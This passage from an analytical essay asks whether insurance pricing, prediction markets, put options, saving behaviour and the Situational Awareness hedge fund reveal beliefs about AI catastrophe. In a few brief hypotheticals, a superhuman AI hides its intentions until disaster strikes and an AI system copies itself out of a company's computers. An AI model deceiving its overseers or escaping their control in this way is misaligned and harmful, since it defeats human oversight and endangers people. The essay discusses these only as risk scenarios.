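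Aon's Kevin Kalinich has explained the exclusions by saying that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one faulty model. An insurer could reasonably refuse that risk even if it thought the probability was tiny, so the exclusions do not necessarily mean that insurers consider AI dangerous.

The claims that worry insurers are also fairly mundane. A Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary described a nonexistent lawsuit against it. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot offered in error. Insurers would want to exclude such claims whether or not an AI catastrophe was coming, so the exclusions are only weak evidence that one is.

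In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so its objection isn't evidence that the risk is small.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money, receive high interest, and lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers.

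The proposal assumes that investors lose 2% of their money in an average year and want a further 8% to 12%, four to six times that loss, for bearing an unfamiliar risk. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers paid $10 million each per year, the bonds would raise between about $350 million and $500 million. Anyone who read the 14% as the probability of disaster would overestimate it by a factor of seven.

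Part of the extra return would compensate investors for the risk of losing money on the bonds and on AI shares at the same time, since an AI disaster would probably cause those shares to crash too. The proposal suggests that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk might be higher than developers assume. That inference is weak, because investors also avoid products they can't analyse.

The bonds that insurers have considered for AI data centres would mainly cover earthquakes and hurricanes, not AI catastrophe. Singh, in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, describes plans for up to $1 billion of cover per project. Bonds covering cyberattacks are more relevant, but Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that none had reached the main institutional market that year. He attributed this to general conditions in the insurance market, not to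 AI.

### What nuclear premiums reveal

Nuclear power is the best precedent for pricing a rare and enormous accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what US nuclear operators owe the public. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators buy $500 million of coverage for each site from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to $158 million per reactor. The two layers total $15.5 billion, excluding a possible 5% surcharge (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If damages exceed that total, Congress decides whether to provide more.

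In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22%. If the whole premium went towards accidents that used up the cover, it would pay for one every 450 years per reactor, or about one every five years across the 94 operating US reactors. But the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurance pool about $71 million, roughly half of the cover then available. Most of the premium must therefore pay for smaller claims, running costs, capital and uncertainty.

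The premium also doesn't reflect how bad the worst accident would be, because the pool pays $500 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion.

In *Capping Environmental Liability*, the economists Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated how much a liability cap saved the operator of a Canadian reactor each year. The operator paid C$125,000 a year for C$75 million of cover. After allowing for the insurer's costs, they took the expected payout to be C$87,500. They combined this figure with expert guesses about the worst possible accident to fit a curve linking the size of accidents to their probability, and used the curve to estimate the saving.

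| Damage from the worst accident | Saving if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | Saving if its yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | C$0.7 million | C$1.4 million |
| C$10 billion | C$15 million | C$16 million |
| C$100 billion | C$164 million | C$208 million |

The same premium is consistent with every figure in the table. A one-in-a-million annual chance of C$100 billion in damage averages C$100,000 a year, so almost all of the C$164 million comes from the shape the economists assumed for the curve.

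The American estimates were just as uncertain. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued the subsidy from the liability cap at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that this was four to ten times too high because the earlier study had misread the insurance contracts. Heyes later disowned the whole approach in an article for the Cato Institute (2002). He wrote that the approach assumed somebody at the insurance company knew the true odds, when the real situation was "symmetric ignorance".

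Nuclear premiums are more useful for comparing reactors. Insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and Trout and colleagues report that premiums can differ by up to about 40% depending on what the engineers find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers successfully price the part of the risk they bear.

Nuclear power also shows that insurers can exclude a risk from all ordinary policies without being alarmed by it. US property and liability policies outside the special nuclear pool all exclude nuclear accidents, because the pool already covers them.

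Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI developers, who would be liable up to a cap without proof of fault and would have to buy insurance. He argues that premiums for uncapped liability would be prohibitive, and that a cap far above $200 billion would mostly make companies reduce their activity rather than take more care. Such a law would produce a market price for large AI accidents, but that price would exclude losses above the cap, as the nuclear price does.

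### Why a contract on extinction should trade near zero

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 30 cents, traders together give the event a chance of roughly 30%. This works because traders who think the chance is higher can profit by buying, and those who think it is lower can profit by selling.

On extinction the buyers can't profit. Let p be a trader's probability of the disaster and s the chance that a winner could still collect and spend the money. In the remaining disaster futures money is worthless, so the trader doesn't care what happens to the stake. The highest price worth paying is

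price = p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

If winners can always collect (s = 1), the price equals p. If they can collect in one disaster in ten, a trader who sees a 10% risk should pay only 1.1 cents. If they can never collect, the price is zero, even for a trader who is 90% sure that everyone will die. A prepaid bet avoids this problem because the pessimist receives the money up front, while an exchange pays winners after the outcome.

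A related bias can affect other contracts. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* describes a contract that pays $1 half the time and, when it doesn't pay, has a one in three chance of refunding the trader. The contract is worth 60 cents, even though the event has only a 50% chance. Similarly, a contract on a treaty that prevents extinction should trade slightly too high, because in some futures where the treaty fails, the traders are dead and their losses don't matter to them. With an extinction risk of about 1% before the contract ends, the error is a fraction of a cent.

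### Delays, fees and long odds

A contract on extinction may trade well above zero because betting against it earns less than a safe investment. Suppose it trades at 5 cents and settles in three years. Someone certain that humanity will survive can bet against it for 95 cents and collect $1, a gain of about 5%. Government bonds paying 4% a year would earn 12% over the same period.

The table shows the effect on a contract for an event whose true chance is 1%, assuming winners can collect, traders want a 4% annual return and the exchange pays no interest on stakes.

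| Time until payment | Prices that nobody has a reason to correct |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 to 1.3 cents |
| 1 year | 1.0 to 4.8 cents |
| 3 years | 0.9 to 12.0 cents |
| 10 years | 0.7 to 33.1 cents |

If a prediction market pays no interest on stakes, a few enthusiasts could keep the price of a ten-year contract at 30 cents without anyone finding it profitable to bet against them. Paying interest would narrow the range of prices that can persist in this way.

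Fees further widen the gap between price and probability. A trader who bets at 99 cents that nothing will happen can gain only one cent, and a half-cent fee takes half of that. The trader also has to risk $99 to win $1. And if an exchange quotes only whole cents, its prices can't show the difference between a risk of 0.12% and one of 1%.

### Prices on real disasters and on AI

Pietruska's *What is the real cost of betting on weather catastrophes?* describes real-money contracts on hurricanes and earthquakes at Kalshi and Polymarket, and betting on the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, which caused between $76 billion and $131 billion in damage.

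The prices available for AI extinction are much poorer evidence, because they come from sites that don't use real money. One market on Manifold, a play-money site, asks which organisation would be responsible if AI wiped out humanity. It has shown Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google at 35%. Only one answer can be right, so the probabilities should total no more than 100%, but they add up to well over 300%. Only a few hundred units of play money were involved, so traders had little reason to fix the inconsistency.

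Another Manifold market is on whether humanity will go extinct before 2030. Its rules refer to biological humans, and one trader pointed out that if everyone uploaded their minds to computers, those who had bet on extinction would win and could collect.

In October 2025, Metaculus, which rewards accuracy with points, had a 1% forecast on the question *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017). The site also gave a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period this century. Forecasters would probably survive such a fall and earn their points, but they could not earn any after extinction, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the two forecasts reflects their beliefs.

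### Contracts on warning signs

One way to fix markets on extinction is to trade on events that would happen before it or instead of it. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* recommends contracts on near misses, which leave people alive to collect the payout. It also argues more broadly that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct this.

For AI, a near miss might be a system that copies itself out of a company's computers and does serious damage before engineers stop it. If a contract paying $1 for such an event traded at 20 cents, and one near miss in ten would have ended in extinction, the implied risk would be 2%. The market supplies only the 20%. Worried experts and sceptics disagree about the one-in-ten figure, and no contract can settle it.

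Contracts on AI laws also pay out while people are alive, but their prices mostly reflect politics. Traders might put a 60% chance on strict limits on AI because legislators fear extinction, or because voters dislike data centres.

### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes trading tickets to a shelter, which would stay valuable until just before a disaster. The shelter would be in a mine, stocked with food and staffed by experts, with thirty places for amateurs. People would buy tickets for those places years ahead, each valid for a set period. The tickets would become more valuable as a disaster became more likely, and holders could sell them at a profit while there was still time to spend it.

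Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth, so *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each shelter with a hotel that offers similar comforts but no protection. The signal is the price of a refuge ticket measured in hotel tickets.

Suppose a week in the hotel is worth $500, and being in the shelter during a disaster is worth another $5 million. If the chance of disaster that week is 1 in 100,000, the refuge ticket is worth $550, or 1.1 hotel tickets. If the chance doubles, the refuge ticket is worth $600, or 1.2 hotel tickets. Hanson would also sell tickets valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, to learn whether traders expect the policy to make disaster more or less likely.

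One reader objected that the authorities would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied that prices are still useful as long as there is a fair chance that the shelter will honour the tickets and this chance doesn't depend on the policy under discussion.

AI raises a harder problem, because ticket prices reflect only disasters that the refuge would survive. A mine might protect people from a pandemic designed with AI's help, but it would offer little protection from a superhuman system trying to kill everyone. If traders were sure that such a system was coming, they would value the refuge no more than the hotel, and the ratio would be the same as in a perfectly safe world.

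### Markets that settle on later prices

Another fix is to pay traders according to what better-informed people believe later. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) turn a similar idea into a precise mechanism in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. People make predictions one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After each prediction, the market has a fixed probability of ending. When it ends, the organiser pays all but a few participants according to how close their predictions were to the final one.

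The last forecaster has seen everyone else's predictions and may have more information, so that person's forecast is used in place of the actual outcome. A forecaster who expects later participants to be well informed and honest does best by being honest too. Forecasters don't have to wait until 2100, or survive a catastrophe, to be paid.

Nothing outside the market ties the final prediction to reality. If everyone expects later forecasters to say 5%, forecasters profit by saying 5%, whatever the evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that an ordinary market that settles on its own price is a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way, and 75% of its predictions were correct. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so this result is not evidence that the method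 works.

Like reciprocal scoring, markets of this kind can summarise what informed people think about AI extinction but can't show that those people are right.

### The largest disaster that can have a price

Insurers can pay for AI losses only up to a limit. Dedicated AI policies cover up to $50 million, and Kalinich thinks the industry could absorb a single loss of about $500 million. A compulsory pool like the nuclear industry's could raise the limit to perhaps $16 billion. Trout and colleagues treat losses above about $50 billion as nearly uninsurable without government help.

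Prediction markets can cover much larger disasters than insurance can, because the payout doesn't grow with the damage. A trader who bet $100 on the Los Angeles fires needed only a working exchange to get paid, however many houses burned. In principle, the same kind of contract could cover the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller AI catastrophe, an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The forecast's 2050 horizon is too long for a single contract, but a series of one-year contracts would give a usable price for each year.

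Market prices become less reliable as forecasts when a disaster threatens the exchange, the banks or the value of money. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would probably do so, and traders who expect trouble collecting would pay less for a contract than their estimate of the probability implies. Prices would therefore understate the danger more as the disaster got larger, and at extinction they would contain no information about it.

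## Forecasters' own investments, debts and savings

Another way to test a forecast of AI catastrophe is to compare it with the forecaster's own finances. Tyler Cowen has made this comparison for years and thinks most people who predict disaster don't invest as if they believed it. How fair this criticism is depends on what kind of disaster they expect and how soon.

### Cowen's challenge

Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) describes Cowen asking people worried about AI whether they are short the market. Many say there is no way to short the apocalypse. He replies that things would probably get worse before the end, so a pessimist could bet on falling prices or larger price swings and spend the profits relieving suffering in Somalia for the few years left. At a conference in Berkeley, many people told him the end would come as a complete surprise because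 a superhuman AI would hide its intentions. Cowen pointed out that their view implied markets would not fall even partly in advance.

The same month, Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) listed ten answers it described as "first-order wrong", including "Why should I have to gamble?", "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" It replied to the first that, given effective altruists' other views, this would be hedging, not gambling, and left most of the others for readers to refute.

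His August 2026 version is more modest and harder to dismiss. He suggests keeping most of a portfolio in ordinary investments and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way. He argues that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, well before everyone dies, in which the puts would pay out. If nothing happens, the money went on insurance that turned out to be unnecessary.

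Marginal Revolution also rejects AI shares as evidence of belief, because shares earn a normal return even if their owner is completely wrong about AI, whereas short positions "reveal your true soul". The blog doesn't ask anyone to bet against the market overall, and comes close to agreeing with the investor Victor Niederhoffer, who thought that nobody should ever do so.

### Whether the puts are insurance

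Tom Chivers had replied that shorting is a terrible idea if the likeliest outcome is a boom, and pointless if the alternative is that everyone dies. His first point applies to an ordinary short position, but someone who buys puts can keep the rest of their money in shares and profit from a boom. His second point holds only if a disaster comes without warning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as Zvi, objects to the comparison with insurance in *AI #88*. People buy fire insurance because they will need money badly if their house burns down, but nobody needs money after extinction. He argues that a pessimist should therefore buy puts only if they are cheap enough to be a good investment after taxes, fees and the risk of not being paid. The argument holds for extinction itself but not for the months before, when someone who has lost a job to AI, or who is trying to get a treaty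 signed, might need money more than ever.

In a reply that Zvi's newsletter also quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that it is fair to ask why someone won't bet on exactly what they predict. He thinks it is almost never fair to say that someone doesn't believe their prediction just because they haven't adopted some market strategy, since the strategy can lose money even if the prediction comes true. He knew people who expected COVID-19 to spread, but nobody who foresaw that the stock market would plunge and then rebound. The physicist Leo Szilard worked out in 1933 that nuclear weapons were possible, but didn't make a fortune from it.

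Yudkowsky is right that people can't reliably work out years in advance how markets will respond to an event. But Cowen's advice works if the market falls deeply just once, whatever happens afterwards. Yudkowsky's example gives Cowen some support, because acquaintances who saw the pandemic coming made eight times their money by betting on volatility and against cruise companies. But they bet when the danger was close and hadn't paid premiums for a decade. Someone who expects to recognise an AI emergency before other investors do could reasonably wait as well.

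Cowen has long made a version of this argument. According to a reader quoted by Zvi, he used 30-year mortgage rates as evidence against catastrophic risk in a talk in July 2008. Zvi thinks this shows that the argument proves too much. He knew of nobody in 2008 who expected AI to frighten markets by 2009, so it would have made no sense for them to bet on a crash, and he asks whether Alan Turing should have been short the market in the 1950s. American shares lost nearly half their value in the eight months after the talk because of the banking crisis. Anyone who had bought puts out of fear of AI would have made a lot of money, but the profit would not have been evidence about AI.

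Rohit Krishnan, writing in Strange Loop Canon, makes a better argument against people who expect no warning. If they could persuade others that the danger is real, prices would move and their bets would pay off. He argues that to justify making no bet, they have to believe both that they are right and that nobody else will find out in time. That is an awkward position for campaigners, who are trying to convince people of the danger.

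Index puts might not pay off even if a campaign succeeded, though. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, chip shares fell 5.9% in a day and the S&P 500 fell 0.48%. A campaigner who expected to win would do better to buy puts on chip companies.

### What a put has to pay

Suppose a put option costs $1, lasts a year and pays $50 if the market crashes. Let c be the chance each year of an AI catastrophe, and let w be the chance that the catastrophe begins with a usable warning phase, in which prices crash while exchanges still pay and there is time to use the money. The buyer expects to receive 50 × c × w from AI disasters, so the put breaks even if

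c × w = 1/50 = 2%.

Crashes unrelated to AI help the buyer. If a deep enough one happens about once in 200 years, the buyer gets back an average of 25 cents per dollar spent from such crashes, so c × w needs to be only 1.5%.

The table leaves ordinary crashes out and gives the average return on each dollar under different beliefs about AI.

| Belief about catastrophe | Chance per year | Chance of a usable warning | Average return on $1 |
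|---|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2100 | 0.3% | 100% | $0.15 |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 100% | $0.52 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 100% | $3.35 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 50% | $1.67 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 5% | $0.17 |

The concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, so at this price they would lose 85 cents of every dollar on average, even if every disaster gave plenty of warning. Cowen's puts suit people who expect a catastrophe soon and also expect to see it coming. Most people who worry about AI don't meet both conditions, so their refusal to buy the puts is weak evidence about whether they are sincere. Refusal is stronger evidence when someone predicts disaster within a few years and describes a long, visible breakdown beforehand.

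The payout on a real put depends on how far the market falls. Suppose the market index stands at 100, and a put that pays for any fall below 60 costs 0.50. If the index ends the year at 35, the put pays 25, which is 50 times its cost. If the index ends at 50, the put pays only 20 times its cost, and the break-even chance rises to 5%. If it ends at 62, as it would after the 38% fall in Citrini's imagined crisis, the put pays nothing. Puts become much more expensive in a panic, though, so buyers who sell quickly, before the year is up, might still profit from a smaller fall.

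The path to the disaster matters at least as much as its depth:

- If AI kills everyone suddenly, w is close to zero and the puts are worthless, however likely the disaster is.
- In a slow collapse, with companies failing and governments losing control over several years, w could be close to 100%, and a buyer who puts the chance above 2% a year should come out ahead.
- If a boom comes first, the result depends on which puts the person bought. Suppose the index climbs from 100 to 250 over three years and then falls 60%, back to 100. A single long-lasting put that pays below 60 would expire worthless. Someone who bought a new put every year, as Cowen recommends, would by then hold one that pays below 150, and would collect 50.

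Share prices could also keep rising while people lose control of events, since companies run by AI might be extremely profitable. The puts would then never pay off, despite plenty of warning before the disaster.

Cowen also suggested betting on volatility, but holding that bet for years is expensive. Ordinary investors can't buy the main index of expected price swings directly, and funds that track it through futures contracts usually lose money while investors wait. One such fund lost about 90% of its value in around five years.

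Some professional investors buy protection of this kind. Universa Investments, a hedge fund, aims to profit from sharp market falls, a strategy known as tail-risk hedging (Fortune, 2024). Its founder, Mark Spitznagel, is a well-known pessimist about debt and central banks. Because many investors buy puts for reasons unrelated to AI, buying them is weak evidence that someone fears AI in particular.

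The same arithmetic applies to people who dismiss the danger. Someone who thinks the total chance of a deep crash, from AI or anything else, is well below 2% a year should be willing to sell these puts, taking $1 now and promising to pay $50 if the crash happens. Few amateurs would, because one crash could ruin them.

### Whether a pessimist should own shares

Matthew Yglesias, a political writer, says in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that most of the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI was optimistic. He followed their advice to buy Nvidia and did well. Their advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares, which he ignored, would also have paid off. Some of them recommend call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises sharply.

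Yglesias splits the AI safety view into two claims, that AI will transform the economy and that there is a nontrivial chance it will then kill everyone. The second claim drives its supporters' policy proposals, and the first matters more for investing. For an investor, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is a bubble. But he finds it "a little embarrassing" that the safety view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

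He is largely right about the direction of the trade. But a worried person's Nvidia shares are then evidence only of the first claim, as Cowen also argues, because an optimist would have bought the same shares.

Another argument for owning shares comes from a standard model of portfolio choice. In a November 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, excerpted in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a hypothetical investor divides savings between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. A higher risk of doom makes this investor spend more now but doesn't change how they divide their savings, because extinction makes all three assets equally worthless.

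With a single type of share, the usual formula for this choice is

fraction of savings in shares = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ is the average return on shares, r is the safe return, σ is how much share returns vary from year to year, and γ is again how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If shares return four percentage points more than bonds, σ is 16% and γ is 3, the answer is about 52%. Extinction risk appears nowhere in the formula.

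A crash that people survive, by contrast, lowers the fraction of savings an investor should hold in shares. If the investor adds a 2% chance each year that shares will halve, the average return drops by a percentage point and returns vary more, so the fraction falls to about a third. It reaches zero only if the investor thinks such a crash has an 8% chance every year, or about a 57% chance of happening at least once in a decade. Only people more pessimistic than that should bet against the market overall.

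The model therefore supports Niederhoffer's rule for almost everyone. It doesn't refute Cowen's argument, because its investor can't buy puts and the model assumes that returns behave the same way every year until the end, which rules out a warning phase.

### Borrowing at a fixed rate

Chow and colleagues suggest another trade. If markets are wrong about how soon transformative AI will arrive, people with more accurate forecasts can borrow cheaply today and spend the money on something useful, such as AI safety research. Someone who expects extinction would expect never to repay the loan, and someone who expects a boom would expect to repay it easily. For most people, a fixed-rate mortgage is the only large loan of this kind they can get.

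Zvi took out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021, partly for this reason. By September 2026, 30-year US government bonds paid more than 5.3%, so he could lend at more than twice the rate he had borrowed at. But inflation and deficits probably contributed more to the rise in rates than AI did, and millions of homeowners took out similar loans in 2021 because they were cheap.

A risk of extinction reduces the expected annual cost of a loan by the hazard rate, which is the yearly probability of extinction. Suppose a household can borrow at a rate two percentage points higher than it earns on safe savings, and was content with its spending before it heard about AI. It should borrow to spend more now only if it believes the hazard rate is above 2% a year, which is about an 18% risk over ten years. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% by 2100, the expected cost falls by only 0.3 percentage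 points.

Debt is a bad idea for people who mainly fear an AI disaster that people would survive. If AI causes mass unemployment, borrowers who lose their wages could lose their homes, and if it also makes prices fall, their payments become harder to afford. Someone without a mortgage may therefore fear that AI will take jobs, while someone with a large one may fear extinction, expect a boom, or have no opinion about AI.

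### Saving less for retirement

The Model Thinking post lists two more tests, spending more now and no longer paying into a pension. Again, the size of the expected effect is easy to exaggerate. Imagine someone who will earn money during one half of adult life and be retired for the other half, with no interest on savings. If there is no danger, this person saves half of what they earn. If there is a chance p of dying before retirement, they should save

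s = (1 − p)^(1/γ) / (1 + (1 − p)^(1/γ))

| Chance that AI kills everyone before retirement | Fraction saved if γ = 1 | Fraction saved if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 9% | 48% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% | 24% |

The second row is roughly right for a 35-year-old who accepts the concerned experts' 20% risk by 2100. That person should save slightly less, but the difference would be too small to notice in their bank statements. According to the post, the risk of death also affects spending much less when γ is high.

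Some people are better off if they keep paying into a pension, even if they are convinced they won't live to draw it. Many American employers match part of what their workers contribute. Workers whose employers match their contributions dollar for dollar can usually withdraw the money early once the match belongs to them, pay tax and a 10% penalty, and still come out ahead.

Zvi adds that extra spending often does little for a person's happiness, while not having to worry about running out of money does a lot. He advises worried people to stay prepared for a future in which there is no doom. This is sensible advice, but the behaviour of people who follow it can't show how worried they are.

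Evidence about what people who fear AI do with their savings is mostly anecdotal. A reader of Strange Loop Canon has come across people who are proud of not saving for retirement because of AI, but doubts that AI is the whole reason, since people have long made thin excuses for not saving. A survey would need to ask people how likely they think a disaster is and when they expect it, then compare people of similar age and income.

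### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod looked for a similar link between saving and the threat of nuclear war. He compared the private saving rate in the United States since the Second World War with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. But the *Bulletin* had moved the clock only eleven times by then, so other slow changes over those decades, such as those in taxes, pensions, inflation or the age of the population, could have produced the same pattern.

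Slemrod (1990) compared rich countries using surveys that asked people how likely they thought a world war was. In countries where the share who thought it likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4.1 points lower.

That seems too large for fear of war to explain by itself. If only the extra 10% of people who were frightened changed their behaviour, each would have to cut their saving by about 41% of income, and few people save that much. The surveys might have measured a mood that affected everyone, or countries with more fear might have differed in other ways, such as having more generous state pensions. It is hard to tell with only a couple of dozen rich countries to compare.

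Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett then studied individuals, which avoids the problem of differences between countries. Their 1993 analysis of a survey of Americans from around the end of the Cold War linked a reduced expectation of nuclear war to greater personal saving. This is the most relevant of the three designs for AI because it connects a person's fear to the same person's finances. Its main weakness is that people reported their own saving, and someone whose life is going well may both be more optimistic about world peace and have more money to save.

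All three results are in the direction economic theory predicts, which is some reason to expect that people who are really afraid of AI will save less. They don't show how much less, and nuclear war is an imperfect comparison because many people expected to survive one and might have wanted savings afterwards.

### Careers and donations

Cowen's $10,000 a year for puts is small compared with what some people give up in their careers. A programmer who leaves a job paying $400,000 for one at a safety charity paying $150,000 gives up $250,000 a year, 25 times the cost of the puts. Krishnan lists time and reputation among the few things that people who expect no warning can still bet. Zvi asks whether any financial trade is a better use of money than trying to prevent the disaster. For someone with useful skills, it probably isn't.

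Jobs are hard to interpret too. People who leave AI companies in alarm often give up money to do it, as Jacob Coxon did. Those who stay may think the danger is exaggerated, may want to make the company safer from inside, or may like the pay. Yglesias says he should have earned shares at Anthropic, which would have made him rich whichever of these was his reason for working there. Safety work can also bring interesting colleagues and status, so taking a lower salary to do it can be less of a sacrifice than it looks.

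Some donors to AI safety research invest in AI companies on purpose, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, their shares rise just when safety research most needs the money. A commenter on a post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares these donors to climate donors who invest in oil companies, and wants them to sell their AI shares because of the conflict of interest.

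A crash in AI shares would also shrink the budgets of many safety organisations at once. Puts on AI companies would protect those budgets, so Cowen's advice makes sense for these donors even if they expect no catastrophe.

### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has bet heavily on his beliefs about AI. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) warned of the danger of superintelligence and argued that AI would advance very quickly and need enormous quantities of chips, power and data centres. Later that year he started a hedge fund with the same name. According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), the fund began with about $225 million and gained 193% after fees in 2025.

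*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists $13.68 billion of holdings for the fund at the end of March 2026, including $8.46 billion of puts on nearly every major AI chip company. The puts are counted at the value of the shares they cover, not what the fund paid for the options. The fund also held shares in bitcoin miners that were turning their sites into AI data centres. So Aschenbrenner held the kind of position Cowen asks for, though puts on chip companies are an odd way to bet on catastrophe. They would pay off if investors had overvalued chip companies, or protect the fund's other AI holdings.

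By the end of June the fund had gained 439% for the year. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that some banks had offered to lend it four to five times its capital. Barclays refused to take it on as a client because so much of its money was in one sector.

In July AI shares fell, and the banks demanded more collateral. The German report says that the fund held about $4 of shares for every dollar of its own money. Suppose such a fund has $100 of its own and has borrowed $300 to hold $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, it has $360 of shares and only $60 of its own money, a ratio of six to one. To get back to four to one, it has to sell a third of its shares at the lower price. After another 10% fall, it has $36 left, so it has lost 64% of its money on a 19% fall in the shares.

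Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67% in July. In a letter to investors quoted by Sen and Saini (2026), he compared the episode to a bank run and complained that other traders had targeted stocks publicly associated with the fund. The fund's bets against software companies such as Adobe also lost money, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

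After negotiating overnight, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, at a discount just before the market opened on 30 July. Those shares rose by 20% or more that day, according to the German report. The losses also hurt other firms. Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, lost roughly $15 billion in July. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported in August that the US financial regulator had demanded information about the fund from major banks.

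The collapse is weak evidence about Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI progress. Companies were still building the data centres he had predicted, as The Decoder notes, and investors had begun to doubt that the spending would earn enough. A fund with the same shares and no debt would have lost money that month and then gained from the rebound.

The early gains don't cleanly measure the accuracy of his forecast either, because borrowing can multiply profits as well as losses. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. By then, $100 invested at the start of 2025 would have become about $550, while $100 invested on 1 July 2026 would have fallen to $35, even though both investments backed the same view of AI.

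In a letter dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong. That is true for a fund with lenders, because they can force it to sell before it turns out to be right, but it isn't true for a forecaster. The fall in chip shares in July doesn't make a prediction that AI will transform the economy false.

Aschenbrenner hasn't become any less confident. In the same letter he predicted that, unless AI is banned, "a civilization of alien geniuses" will exist by 2028, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. By the end of September the fund was back in AI shares and call options without borrowed money. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that all the holdings listed in its filing then fell. SharonAI, the largest shareholding mentioned, dropped 58% in October, though the fund may have sold some of its holdings before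 that. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports he is considering a return to leveraged trading.

The episode is a good reason not to demand large short positions from people who expect disaster. A short seller faces the same margin calls, and a boom before the disaster would bankrupt them even if they were right about how it ends. Put options avoid this, because a pessimist who buys them too early year after year loses only the premiums. That is why the August 2026 version of Cowen's challenge is better than the earlier ones.

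## Government and company policy as evidence

Governments and AI companies have far more money than any individual forecaster, and their budgets and laws are partly public. If officials or executives thought AI had even a 1% chance of killing everyone, we might expect them to spend heavily on preventing it. Economists' estimates of how much they should spend range from nothing to nearly everything.

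### What removing a small risk is worth

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept for certain death. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one of them a year on average, together they are asking for $10 million per expected death.

By the same arithmetic, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than the US produces per person in a year (about $85,000). The table applies this to the forecasts of AI extinction or catastrophe, spreading each risk evenly over its period. The last column shows what the 340 million Americans alone should pay each year to remove one hundredth of the risk.

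| Forecast | Value of removing one year's risk, per person | Value to the US of removing a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% by 2100 (sceptics) | $160 | $0.55 billion |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | $510 | $1.7 billion |
| 3% by 2100 (median expert) | $4,100 | $14 billion |
| 20% by 2100 (concerned experts) | $30,000 | $100 billion |
| 10% within ten years | $105,000 | $360 billion |

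The method breaks down for large risks because nobody can pay more than they have. It also leaves out future generations, so its estimates are too low for anyone who cares about those generations. It is fairly robust for small risks, and even the sceptics' forecast justifies spending about half a billion dollars a year if that would remove a hundredth of the risk.

### Jones's estimate

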